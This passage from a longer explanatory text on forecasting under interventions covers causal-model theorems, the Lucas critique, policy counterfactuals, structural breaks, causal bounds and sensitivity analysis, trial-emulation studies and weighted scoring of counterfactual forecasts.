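A model can do well after one mild shift without any causal knowledge. But in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any decision-maker that can do well after all shifts of a certain kind has, in effect, learned a causal model. An observer who saw only its decisions under each shift could reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for all the variables that influence how well the decisions turn out.

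The proof works by finding the point at which a decision changes. Suppose a program bets on whether Y will be 1 or 0 and wins a dollar if it is right. In a share q of cases, someone sets X to 1, and in the rest someone sets Y to 0. The program knows q but not which kind of case it faces. It should bet on 1 only if q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is more than 0.5. If it always bets optimally and switches to betting on 1 when q passes 0.625, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. One can find the other probabilities in the same way, using other mixtures of interventions.

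The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision-maker does well under every shift that sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such shifts. This includes shifts in variables that the decision-maker can't observe.
- The decision-maker knows which shift has happened. (Adapting without being told is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.)
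- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The decision doesn't affect the environment. Betting on Y qualifies, but treating a patient doesn't.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, for example one where a variable changes the spread of the results but never the average.

The observer can still reconstruct an approximate causal model from decisions that fall slightly short of the best possible. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak arrows. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly the best decisions after any of these shifts.

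Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, so to judge their risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Passive records alone often aren't enough to learn this, because several causal models may fit them.

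The theorem doesn't conflict with the results on the 16 tasks, because each task involved one natural shift and the theorem concerns all possible shifts. Its fourth condition also excludes decisions like a shop owner's choice of price, since the price affects sales. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such decisions but did not prove it.

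## Forecasting under a new policy when the system is changing

A forecast sometimes has to apply to the same people at a later date. They may respond differently by then, because a new policy has changed what they expect or because something unrelated has changed the whole system. Economists have studied both problems closely, since they usually have only the history of one economy to work from.

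### When people know about the policy

In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists often forecast the effect of a policy by putting the planned tax rate or interest rate into equations fitted to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that this method can fail even if the equations described the past perfectly, an argument economists call the Lucas critique. The equations summarise decisions that households and firms make based on what they expect. A new policy changes what it is sensible to expect, so it changes the equations too. In a causal graph, replacing the policy's mechanism can therefore change other mechanisms.

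One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and a firm pays 14% interest. A used machine sells for the price of a new one after any credit, minus the wear. The cost of using the machine for a year then depends on what credit firms expect at the end of that year.

| What firms expect | Price paid plus interest | Resale value | Cost of a year's use |
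|---|---|---|---|
| No credit now or later | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| A permanent 10% credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| A 10% credit now, none next year | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| No credit now, one chance in five of one next year | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |

The standard estimates treated every credit as permanent, which in this example gives a saving of $2.90. But governments use these credits to fight recessions, so firms expect them to end. If a credit lasts one year and the gaps between credits average five years, introducing it cuts the cost from $30.70 to $17.60. That saving is 4.5 times as large, and in Lucas's model so is the effect on the amount of equipment firms want. If firms expect the credit to switch on and off every year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas thought that realistic delays in investment would shrink these ratios, but he still expected the true effect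 to be several times the standard estimate.

His best-known example concerns inflation. Sellers who can get a higher price don't know at first whether demand for their own goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose output is 0.5% above normal for every point by which inflation exceeds expectations, and everyone expects 2%. The records will reliably show output 0.5% above normal in years of 3% inflation and 1% above normal in years of 4%. A government that relies on this pattern and aims for 6% inflation every year will expect output to be 2% above normal. But once people expect 6%, output will return to normal, and the government could not have learned this from more records of the old years.

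Policy can also change how strongly output responds to unexpected price changes. If demand for particular goods and the general price level are equally variable, sellers in Lucas's model attribute half of an unexpected price rise to demand for their own goods. If a new policy triples the variance of the general price level, they attribute only a quarter of the rise to demand for their own goods, and output responds half as much.

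Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of a policy well if it followed a stable rule that firms and households understood. He was much more doubtful about one-off measures, because nobody can tell what people will expect after them.

### Imitating a new rule with past surprises

Economists have usually answered Lucas's critique by modelling how households and firms make decisions and solving the model again under the new policy. This requires many assumptions about their decision-making. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed that for a large family of such models a forecaster can skip most of this work if they know the effects of policy surprises, which are departures from the policymaker's usual behaviour. A surprise can be an unexpected rise in interest rates today or an announcement today that rates will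 be unusually high next year.

The method relies on people caring only about the path of interest rates that they expect. If so, it makes no difference to them whether that path comes from a new rule or from a set of surprises under the old one. There are four steps:

1. Forecast what will happen under the current rule.
2. Estimate from past records how each kind of surprise changes that forecast in every future period.
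3. Find the sizes of the surprises, all revealed today, that would make the new rule hold in every period.
4. Add the effects of those surprises to the forecast.

For example, suppose an oil shortage will push up inflation for two years. The central bank now raises its interest rate by half a percentage point for each point of extra inflation, and under the new rule it would raise the rate by a full point. The numbers below are made up and are in percentage points above normal.

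| | Interest rate, this year | Interest rate, next year | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast under the current rule | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect of a surprise one-point rise this year | +1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Effect of announcing now a one-point rise next year | 0 | +1 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Forecast under the new rule | 1.64 | 0.90 | 1.64 | 0.90 |

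Let a be the size of the first surprise and b the size of the second. Under the new rule, the interest rate has to equal inflation in both years:

1 + a − (2 − 0.25a − 0.5b) = 0

0.5 + b − (1 − 0.25b) = 0

The solution is a = 0.64 and b = 0.40, which gives the last row of the table.

An older method, by the economists Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, uses only one kind of surprise and repeats it each year. In the example, the bank would surprise people with an extra 0.8 points this year and 0.4 points next year. The new rule would hold in both years, but the forecast for this year's inflation would be 1.80 instead of 1.64. This year, people would not yet expect next year's higher rate, so it couldn't reduce this year's inflation.

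McKay and Wolf's method needs two main assumptions. The first is that the economy is linear. Doubling a surprise then doubles its effect, and a cut has the opposite effect to a rise, whatever state the economy is in. The method therefore suits changes in how a central bank responds to economic fluctuations, but is unreliable for changes in its inflation target. The second assumption is that policy affects people only through its expected path. This fails if people also infer other things from policy, as when the sellers in Lucas's example judge a price rise by how volatile policy has made prices. The method therefore doesn't apply to either of Lucas's two inflation results.

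McKay and Wolf point out that most business-cycle models now used to analyse policy satisfy both assumptions. The method therefore agrees with those models, but real households and firms may behave differently. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) accordingly describes this kind of result as a condition on when the method applies, not as a solution to the Lucas critique.

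### With only a few measured surprises

Real rules cover many periods, and a forecaster would need a different kind of surprise for each one. Researchers have usually measured only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available surprises that minimises the sum of squared deviations from the new rule. If only the first surprise in the example were available, the best choice would be 0.8. Next year's interest rate would then be 0.5 instead of the 1.0 the rule requires, a gap large enough to show that the result doesn't describe the new rule.

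They applied this to a shock that makes investment less productive in the United States, using two series of past interest rate surprises, one short-lived and one more gradual. Under a rule that sets the interest rate from last quarter's rate, inflation and output, the Federal Reserve would have cut rates much less than it typically did, and output and inflation would eventually have been somewhat lower. Combining the two surprises matched this rule closely, except for a couple of quarters soon after the shock. No combination matched a rule that keeps the interest rate fixed, because the rate still fell considerably even in the best one.

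In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) found that nearly all the measured surprises changed interest rates only briefly. They fitted four economic models to the measured effects and used the models only to extrapolate to longer-lasting changes. Two of the models have one typical household, and two have many households that differ from one another. In one model of each pair, the firms and unions that set prices and wages look fully ahead, and in the other they give less weight to the distant future.

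The first question was how volatile the American economy would have been from 1960 to 2019 if the Federal Reserve had tried to keep inflation, output and changes in its interest rate small, giving each equal weight.

| | Volatility of output | Volatility of inflation | Volatility of interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3.05 | 1.98 | 2.93 |
| New rule, measured surprises only | 2.15 | 1.80 | 2.84 |
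| New rule, extrapolated with the four models | 1.54 to 1.80 | 1.63 to 1.68 | 3.50 to 3.75 |

The measured surprises are enough to show that output could have been much steadier, and the choice of model matters little. The same was true when Caravello and colleagues estimated that this rule would have cut interest rates to around −5% in the recession after 2008 if rates could have gone below zero.

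The models implied different best policies for the inflation that began in 2021. A simple statistical forecast made that summer showed inflation staying high for a long time, so the best policy depended on the effects of interest rates years ahead. If price-setters look fully ahead, the bank could have promised tighter policy later, kept short-term rates below the forecast, and still reduced inflation with little loss of output. If they discount the distant future, it would have had to raise rates faster than forecast and accept lower output. Both kinds of model fit the measured surprises about equally well, and the surprises alone gave a result too uncertain to be useful.

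Even well-measured kinds of surprise have uncertain effects, and the choice of policy should take this into account. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 1 point, and it estimates that each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5. If it treats the estimate as exact, it will raise the rate by 2 points. But the expected squared miss is then 1, the same as if it did nothing. Raising the rate by 1 point would halve the expected squared miss, because the bank risks less if the effect is far from 0.5.

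Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, compared these two ways of choosing a whole path of interest rates: treating the estimates as exact and allowing for their uncertainty. In simulations based on American data, allowing for the uncertainty gave a lower average loss in at least 95% of the cases they considered. They also applied both methods to the choice the Federal Reserve faced at the start of 2006. Treating the estimates as exact gave a path whose shape and even sign depended on whether the bank announced its plan or surprised people every quarter. Allowing for uncertainty always gave a path that began with a tightening and then partly reversed it. Kitagawa and Martinalli noted that the version without an announcement required large surprises for many quarters in a row, and the public would probably stop being surprised.

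### Why a correct model can lose after a break

Systems also change for reasons unrelated to policy. A structural break is a lasting change in how a system behaves. Since the 1990s, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued that after a break, simple forecasts that ignore causes can be more accurate than forecasts from a model that had every cause right before it.

Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, used this kind of system to show why:

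x(t) = 10 + 0.8 x(t−1) + noise

The average of x is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. At the break, the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the average falls to 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17. The table leaves out the noise and compares a forecaster who keeps using the old equation with one who repeats the last observed value.

| Period after the break | Actual value | Forecast from the old equation | Last value repeated |
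|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 17.5 |

The old equation was exactly right until the break. Afterwards it forecasts a recovery towards 50 in every period, so from period 2 its forecast is always above the last value, even while x is falling. Until someone refits the equation, its forecasts will be at least 6.7 too high. Repeating the last value does not assume a return to any average, so its error soon shrinks to almost nothing. Neither method forecasts the first drop, because nothing in the earlier data points to it.

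Differencing means forecasting the change in a series instead of its level, and its simplest form is repeating the last value. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) describes a version that keeps more of the causal model. The forecaster fits the equation as usual and then differences it, which here gives a forecast of the last value plus 0.8 times the last change. Differencing removes the 10, and the old average with it. From period 2, the errors in the example are as large as those from repeating the last value, but in the opposite direction.

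Differencing makes forecasts worse when there is no break. If the noise has a variance of 1, the correct equation's error variance is 1, while the differenced equation's is 2, because last period's noise also enters the forecast. Repeating the last value does better than differencing in this system, with an error variance of 1.1. Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance, whose value depends on how often breaks occur and how large they are.

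Only breaks that shift the average have this effect, and they have it even if everything else in the model is right. When Hendry and Mizon halved 0.8 to 0.4 in a system with an average of zero, the old equation's forecasts were hardly any worse. In a more extreme test, they left a relevant variable out of the model, halved the 0.8 and raised the 10 to 50. The forecasts still didn't fail, because those changes happened to leave the average at 100.

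After a 1984 British law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, people's holdings of cash and current account money rose by more than 40% in a couple of years (Hendry and Mizon, 2001, *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*). Equations that predicted these holdings from the interest rate on other assets failed badly, while forecasts that repeated the last growth rate did not. The equations worked again once economists subtracted the new interest on current accounts from the return on other assets. In normal times, such equations typically miss by 0.5% to 1.5% of the level. Hendry and Mizon reckon that differencing is better for short-term forecasts once the average shifts by more than about 2%.

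### Taking the level from one forecast and the difference from another

Forecasting by repeating the last value doesn't help in choosing a policy, because the forecast is the same under every policy. Hendry and Mizon imagine a finance minister who sees the best available forecast and launches a major policy in response. It would be absurd for the forecasters to leave their forecast unchanged, but the method that produced it gives them no way to revise it.

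Their solution is to take the level from the robust forecast (one that a past break can't push off course for long) and only the effect of the policy from the causal model:

combined forecast = robust forecast + (model's forecast with the policy − model's forecast without it)

Suppose a robust forecast puts next year's inflation at 3.0%. A causal model forecasts 2.4% without a planned tax rise and 2.1% with it. The combined forecast is 3.0 + (2.1 − 2.4) = 2.7%. If inflation would be 3.0% without the tax rise, the model's forecast for that scenario is 0.6 points too low. As long as the error is the same in both scenarios, subtracting one of the model's forecasts from the other removes it.

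Averaging the robust forecast and the model's forecast with the policy wouldn't do this. The average is 2.55%, which includes half of the model's level error and only half of the policy's effect. It is only 0.15 points off because these two errors happen to have opposite signs. If the policy raised inflation by 0.3 points instead, the correct forecast would be 3.3% and the average would be 2.85%, which is 0.45 points too low.

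Hendry and Mizon note that the model's estimate of the effect is better than assuming no effect as long as it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. If the tax rise lowers inflation by 0.3 points, an estimated reduction of 0.5 points would still improve the robust forecast.

The level error doesn't cancel if the break also changed the policy's effect. If the tax rise now lowers inflation by only 0.15 points, the correct forecast is 2.85%. In the system above, a policy that adds 1 to x every period raises it by 1 in the first period both before and after the break, so the error cancels in a forecast one period ahead. After five periods, the old equation gives a total effect of 3.4, but the true effect is 1.6 because less of each period's effect now carries over to the next. The longer the forecast horizon, the more the break can distort the difference.

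An error in the forecast level also doesn't cancel if the size of the action depends on that level. Suppose the central bank plans to raise interest rates by one point for each point by which forecast inflation exceeds 2%. With a forecast of 2.4%, it would raise rates by 0.4 points, and the model's estimate of the effect might be −0.3 points. But if inflation were heading for 3.0%, the bank would raise rates by one point. The effect would then be −0.75 points, and inflation would be 2.25%, not the 2.7% found by subtracting 0.3 from 3.0%. The forecaster therefore has to calculate the action from the robust forecast before using the model to estimate its effect.

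If the robust forecast is made after people have reacted to the policy's announcement, the latest data already include part of the policy's effect, and adding the whole difference counts that part twice.

The Lucas critique applies to the difference between the model's two forecasts as well as to their level. If people change their behaviour because they have learned of the new policy, that difference will be wrong however good the robust forecast is. Hendry and Mizon assume that the model's response to policy stays the same when policy changes, and they argue that this is often reasonable because many forecast failures come from events unrelated to policy. They proved that the combined forecast is right on average if this assumption holds and the model matched the system before the break. They called the second condition very strong. They did not test the method on real policy changes, so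 the case for it is still mostly theoretical.

Caravello and colleagues also add the estimated effects of policy to a plain forecast, but their forecast comes from a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the recent past of all the variables. Castle and colleagues list vector autoregressions among the models that keep returning to the old average after a break. A forecaster who suspects a recent break could instead use a robust forecast in the first of McKay and Wolf's four steps. The third step would then base the size of the surprises on the robust level, as a rule that responds to inflation requires.

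## The assumptions, and how far a forecast moves if they fail

Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 take a preventive treatment over the winter, and 60 of them (20%) fall ill. Of the 700 who don't take it, 280 (40%) fall ill. The simplest way to forecast the illness rate if everyone took the treatment is to use the 20% rate among the people who did. A forecaster who adjusts for age and health may get a different number, but it will depend on the same six assumptions.

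### Six assumptions behind one number

The action has to be well defined, meaning that the treatment in the records is the one the town plans to give. This fails if the 300 took it all winter and the town plans to hand out a month's supply. In real cases the mismatch can be harder to spot. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance records. One trial, IMPACT, found that a drug combination for chronic lung disease reduced flare-ups by 15%, while the insurance records suggested an increase of 13%. Patients who joined the trial had to stop their usual medicines and patients in ordinary care did not, so the two studies compared different changes of treatment. A mismatch like this can be found in the records only if they include details like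 doses, dates and other medicines.

The forecast also assumes that the records include every confounder. Suppose the treatment does nothing. Frail people fall ill 50% of the time and everyone else 10%, and 25% of the people who took the treatment are frail, compared with 75% of those who didn't. The town's records would look the same, but treating everyone would leave the illness rate at its present 34%. If nobody recorded frailty, the records can't be used to test the assumption, just as the shop's couldn't without a note of which weeks were busy. RCT-DUPLICATE probably had this problem with SAVOR-TIMI, a trial in which a new diabetes drug did no better than a placebo at preventing heart attacks and strokes. Insurance records made the drug look 19% better than an older one that should have had no effect either. Income is a likely confounder, because the new drug cost much more and insurance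 records contain little about patients' incomes.

Overlap is easier to check, at least for characteristics in the records. The forecaster estimates each person's chance of taking the treatment and looks for values close to 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to drop people with such values, so the forecast applies only to the rest.

The forecast also assumes no spillover, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. If the illness is contagious, the 300 would be safer if their neighbours took the treatment too, so 20% is too high. Spillover can also make a forecast too optimistic. A trainee may get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, so training everyone would raise employment by less than a comparison of trainees and non-trainees suggests. Records from one town can't show spillover. Records from many towns might show it, if untreated people do better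 where more of their neighbours take the treatment, but towns differ in other ways too.

The mechanisms also have to stay the same up to the forecast date. A new strain of the illness next winter could make the treatment useless. Old records can show that the effect has changed before, as with the structural breaks in the previous section, but they can't rule out a future change.

Finally, a forecast beyond the observed range needs a formula that holds there. If nobody over 70 took the treatment, the forecaster has to extend a pattern found in younger people. The forecaster can use the records to test that pattern among the young but, as with the half-price sale, can't use them to test whether it continues among 80-year-olds. Trying several plausible formulas shows how much the forecast depends on the choice, though not which formula is right.

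### What remains without the assumptions

A forecaster who doesn't assume the records contain every confounder can still give a range, as the shop owner could. The 300 people who took the treatment had 60 cases, and the other 700 could have had anywhere from 0 to 700 if they had taken it. So the total is between 60 and 760 cases, or 6% to 76% of the town. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) traces this method to a 1990 paper by Manski.

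Weak assumptions can narrow the range. If the treatment never harms anyone, the 420 people who stayed well without it would also have stayed well with it. At most 60 + 280 = 340 people would then fall ill with the treatment, so the range is 6% to 34%. The table applies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Illness rate if everyone takes it | Illness rate if nobody does | Effect of treating everyone, per 100 people |
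|---|---|---|---|
| None about harm or confounding | 6% to 76% | 28% to 58% | 52 fewer cases to 48 more |
| The treatment never harms anyone | 6% to 34% | 34% to 58% | 52 fewer to no change |
| Those who took it were at least as prone to illness as the rest | 6% to 20% | 40% to 58% | 52 fewer to 20 fewer |
| No hidden confounders | 20% | 40% | 20 fewer |

With a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the effect in the first row is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, so *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that such ranges are often uninteresting in practice. Assuming that the treatment never harms anyone doesn't show that it helps, because a treatment with no effect also meets that assumption.

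The third row is more informative. It requires knowing only the direction in which confounders bias the estimate, not a complete list of them. If doctors gave the treatment mainly to people at high risk, it must have prevented at least 20 cases per 100 people. If frail people avoided it, the assumption is false and the conclusion no longer follows. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range, so that readers can see which one a conclusion depends on. A forecaster who needs a single number can instead put a prior on the values inside the range.

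According to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), even the widest range requires a well-defined action, no spillover, and records that are a random sample of the population. If the illness is contagious, the 60 cases among the treated could fall to none once everyone takes the treatment, and the lower limit would be 0% instead of 6%. The range also describes only the winter in the records, so it may not hold for the next one.

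When an assumption fails for only part of the population, the error in the forecast is limited. Suppose 100 of the town's residents never take the treatment because of an allergy, and there are no hidden confounders among the other 900. The forecast for the 900 is still 20%, or 180 cases. The allergic residents add between 0 and 100 cases, so the range for the whole town is 18% to 28%. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) develops this approach of using the extreme values only for the cases without overlap.

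### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Ranges like these allow for any hidden confounder, however implausible. A sensitivity analysis instead asks how strong a confounder would have to be to reverse the conclusion. One common measure is the E-value. *Real Effect or Bias?* (2023) defines it as the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole effect. For a risk ratio R above 1, the formula is

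E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

In the town, people without the treatment were twice as likely to fall ill, so E = 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden trait such as frailty could explain the difference if it were 3.4 times as common among the untreated and made illness 3.4 times as likely. A trait less strongly linked to treatment would need a stronger link to illness, and vice versa. In the frailty example, the two ratios are 3 and 5.

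Smaller effects are easier to explain away. *confoundvis* (2026), which introduces software for these analyses, uses hospital records in which patients who had a heart catheter were 1.2 times as likely to die within 30 days as those who didn't. The E-value for this effect is only 1.7. The software can show how strong a confounder would have to be to reduce the effect to zero, or to below a level that matters, such as 2 deaths per 100 patients.

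Researchers usually judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible by comparing it with the strongest one they measured. But a hidden confounder could be stronger than any measured one, as *confoundvis* notes.

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tested this kind of analysis against an experiment. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of devices, while other users could choose to switch it on. They estimated the feature's effects from the users who had a choice and compared those estimates with the experiment's results. They adjusted for how people used their devices, among other things, and dropped the 32% of devices with poor overlap.

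| | General performance | The outcome the feature targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from users' choices | Matched the experiment | 54-point fall |
| Experiment | Very small increase | 43-point fall |
| Strength a hidden confounder would need to explain the effect away | 1.3% | 75% |

The last row gives the share of the remaining variation in both feature use and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain. Young and Dillon judged that a confounder as influential as total device use, the strongest they had measured, might wipe out the effect on general performance. So the analysis cast doubt on the accurate estimate but not on the biased one.

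The reason is that it measures how hard it would be to reduce an effect to zero, which is hard for a large effect even if its size is wrong. Adding a confounder as influential as device use would have moved the second estimate by only about one point, from 53 to 52. If a hidden confounder caused the error, it was much stronger than device use. Another warning sign, which didn't need an experiment, was that the measured variables predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing among users of the feature.

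### Checks where the right answer is zero

A forecaster can also look for confounding by estimating an effect that should be zero, such as the action's effect on an outcome it can't change. For example, *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC* compares two drug treatments for liver cancer and checks whether one group of patients developed more knee osteoarthritis. The drugs shouldn't affect knees, so a difference would suggest that the groups differed in some other way.

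This check can mislead in both directions. *Negative controls* explains that a false effect may come from measurement error instead of confounding, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and hide a real problem. The control outcome must also share its confounders with the outcome of interest. If frailty affects flu but not knee problems, checking knee problems won't reveal confounding by frailty. *Negative controls and how to use them* describes a method that uses the false effect to correct the main estimate, but it also assumes that the treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount.

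A placebo date tests the same idea over time. Suppose a town starts a free treatment programme in 2025, and its illness rate then falls by 6 points more than a neighbouring town's. The forecaster repeats the calculation as if the programme had started in 2023, using only records from before 2025. If the town's rate was already falling by 5 points more than its neighbour's, most of the apparent effect is probably an existing trend. If the placebo effect is close to zero, the two rates were moving together before 2025, but something other than the programme could still have separated them that year. Repeating the test with several false dates also shows how large an "effect" can arise by chance.

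### Comparisons with randomised trials

Researchers can test several of the assumptions at once by comparing an estimate from passive data with one from a randomised trial of the same action. The economist Robert LaLonde published the classic comparison in 1986. Imbens and Xu describe it and reanalyse the data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024).

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave job training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and mothers on welfare. It chose trainees at random, and in LaLonde's sample the training raised men's earnings in 1978 by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the programme's control group with people from two national surveys and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Overlap was very poor because men in the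 programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the surveys had earned $14,000 and $19,000.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got close to the experimental result by using only survey members who resembled the trainees. They worked with a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also known. Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to that subset. With comparable men from one survey, the estimates centred on the experimental figure of $1,911. With comparable men from the other, the estimates were all negative but very uncertain, while the experimental figure was $306. Improving overlap therefore made the estimates agree with each other, but not always with the experiment.

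Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test on earnings in 1975, before the training began. Every method produced a large negative "effect" with both surveys, even the survey that had yielded an accurate estimate for 1978. They had to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so the failure may only show that those earnings are an important confounder. But a researcher without the experiment would have had no good reason to trust the accurate 1978 estimate.

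RCT-DUPLICATE had much richer data, with more than 100 recorded characteristics per patient. Wang and Schneeweiss registered each analysis plan before looking at the results. They later divided the 32 trials by how closely the insurance records could imitate them.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
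| Database estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

The researchers chose trials that looked feasible to imitate and made the split after seeing the results, so agreement is likely to be lower in other studies. The overall correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 when they removed one or two unusual trials.

In the published figures, 21 of the 32 database estimates fell within the trial's interval after adjustment for confounders, compared with 13 before. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 13%. The reduction estimated from the database records was 43% before adjustment and 18% after.

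Wang and Schneeweiss also checked 35 outcomes for which they already knew roughly what to expect, and 83% came out as expected. These checks were poor at identifying the wrong estimates. For six trials, the database result differed from the trial's by more than chance would explain, and five of those six had passed the checks.

In three of the five, the trial had made patients stop their usual medicines, a mismatch that a check for confounding isn't designed to find. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results*, found that three kinds of mismatch explained nearly all the disagreement beyond chance in 29 of the pairs:

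- The trial started the drug in hospital, where insurance records don't show it.
- Patients had to stop some of their usual medicines to join the trial.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care stopped taking it sooner.

They picked these three from ten candidates using only 29 pairs, so the explanation may fit other trials less well.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and broader review, collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer imitations. The imitations showed little bias on average, but in 17% of pairs the two results differed by a factor of more than about 1.4. The researchers imitating each trial could have known its result, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered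 their plans.

### Forecasting trials before they finish

Forecasting a trial's results before they are known is a stricter test. At the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), Wang and Schneeweiss presented database forecasts of seven trials that were still running when the work began. Six have since produced results. The table gives the rate of the main outcome with one treatment relative to the other, so 1 means no difference.

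| Trial | Result (95% interval) | Forecast | Forecast without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GRADE | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| SEPRA | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| SOUL | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Four of the six adjusted forecasts fell within the trial's interval, compared with three of the unadjusted ones. Two of those four successes are weak evidence because the trials were imprecise. PRONOUNCE stopped early, and SEPRA cut its enrolment target from 2,250 to 1,278, according to *Using real-world data to predict findings of an ongoing phase IV trial*. SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets, is the best evidence for adjustment. Adjustment changed the forecast from a 46% reduction to 15%, and the trial found 14%.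 COBRRA-VTE is the most worrying miss, because the researchers had classed their study as a close imitation of the trial.

Wang and Schneeweiss also proposed a way to forecast a drug's effect in a new use. The forecaster imitates a finished trial of the drug and measures the error, then applies the same method to the new use and corrects for that error. This assumes the error will be about the same both times, which they call untestable in their slides. They tried it on semaglutide, using a trial of the injected drug to correct a forecast for the tablets. The error in imitating the injection trial was small, but its direction depended on whether they matched or weighted patients, so the two versions corrected the forecast in opposite directions.

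## Scoring forecasts about conditions that may not occur

The drug forecasts in the previous section were easy to score because someone ran each trial and counted the outcomes under both treatments. Most forecasts under intervention never get such a test. A doctor may use a model to forecast a patient's risk without surgery, but the patient then has the surgery. An epidemic team may project hospital admissions if 80% of older people get a vaccine, but only 71% do. The gap between such a forecast and what happened combines the forecast's error with the effect of the different conditions. To separate the two, the scorer has to estimate the outcome under the conditions the forecast assumed, which nobody observed.

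### Reweighting the cases that followed the plan

Suppose a model forecasts a patient's risk of a heart attack if they don't take a certain drug, and a hospital wants to test it on the records of 200 patients, all aged 60. The model uses only age, so it gives everyone the same forecast, 30%. The hospital also recorded how severe each patient's disease was, and doctors gave the drug mostly to the patients with severe disease.

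| Disease | Patients | Went without the drug | Heart attacks among those who went without | Weight per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 80 | 8 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Severe | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1/0.2 = 5 |

A forecast of a 30% chance of heart attack without the drug is right on average, even though only 18 of the 100 patients who went without it had heart attacks. Most of those 100 had mild disease, so their 18% rate understates the risk for all 200 patients. With the 1/P weights from earlier sections, the 8 heart attacks among patients with mild disease count as 10, and the other 10 count as 50. That makes 60 among 200 patients, or 30%.

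The same weights work for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a heart attack as 1 and no heart attack as 0. A lower score is better. The table compares the model with a rival forecast of 18% for everyone.

| | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate / forecast rate, unweighted | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Observed rate / forecast rate, weighted | 1.00 | 1.67 |
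| Brier score, unweighted | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Brier score, weighted | 0.210 | 0.224 |

A hospital that looked only at the unweighted scores would choose the rival, which badly understates the risk of going without the drug.

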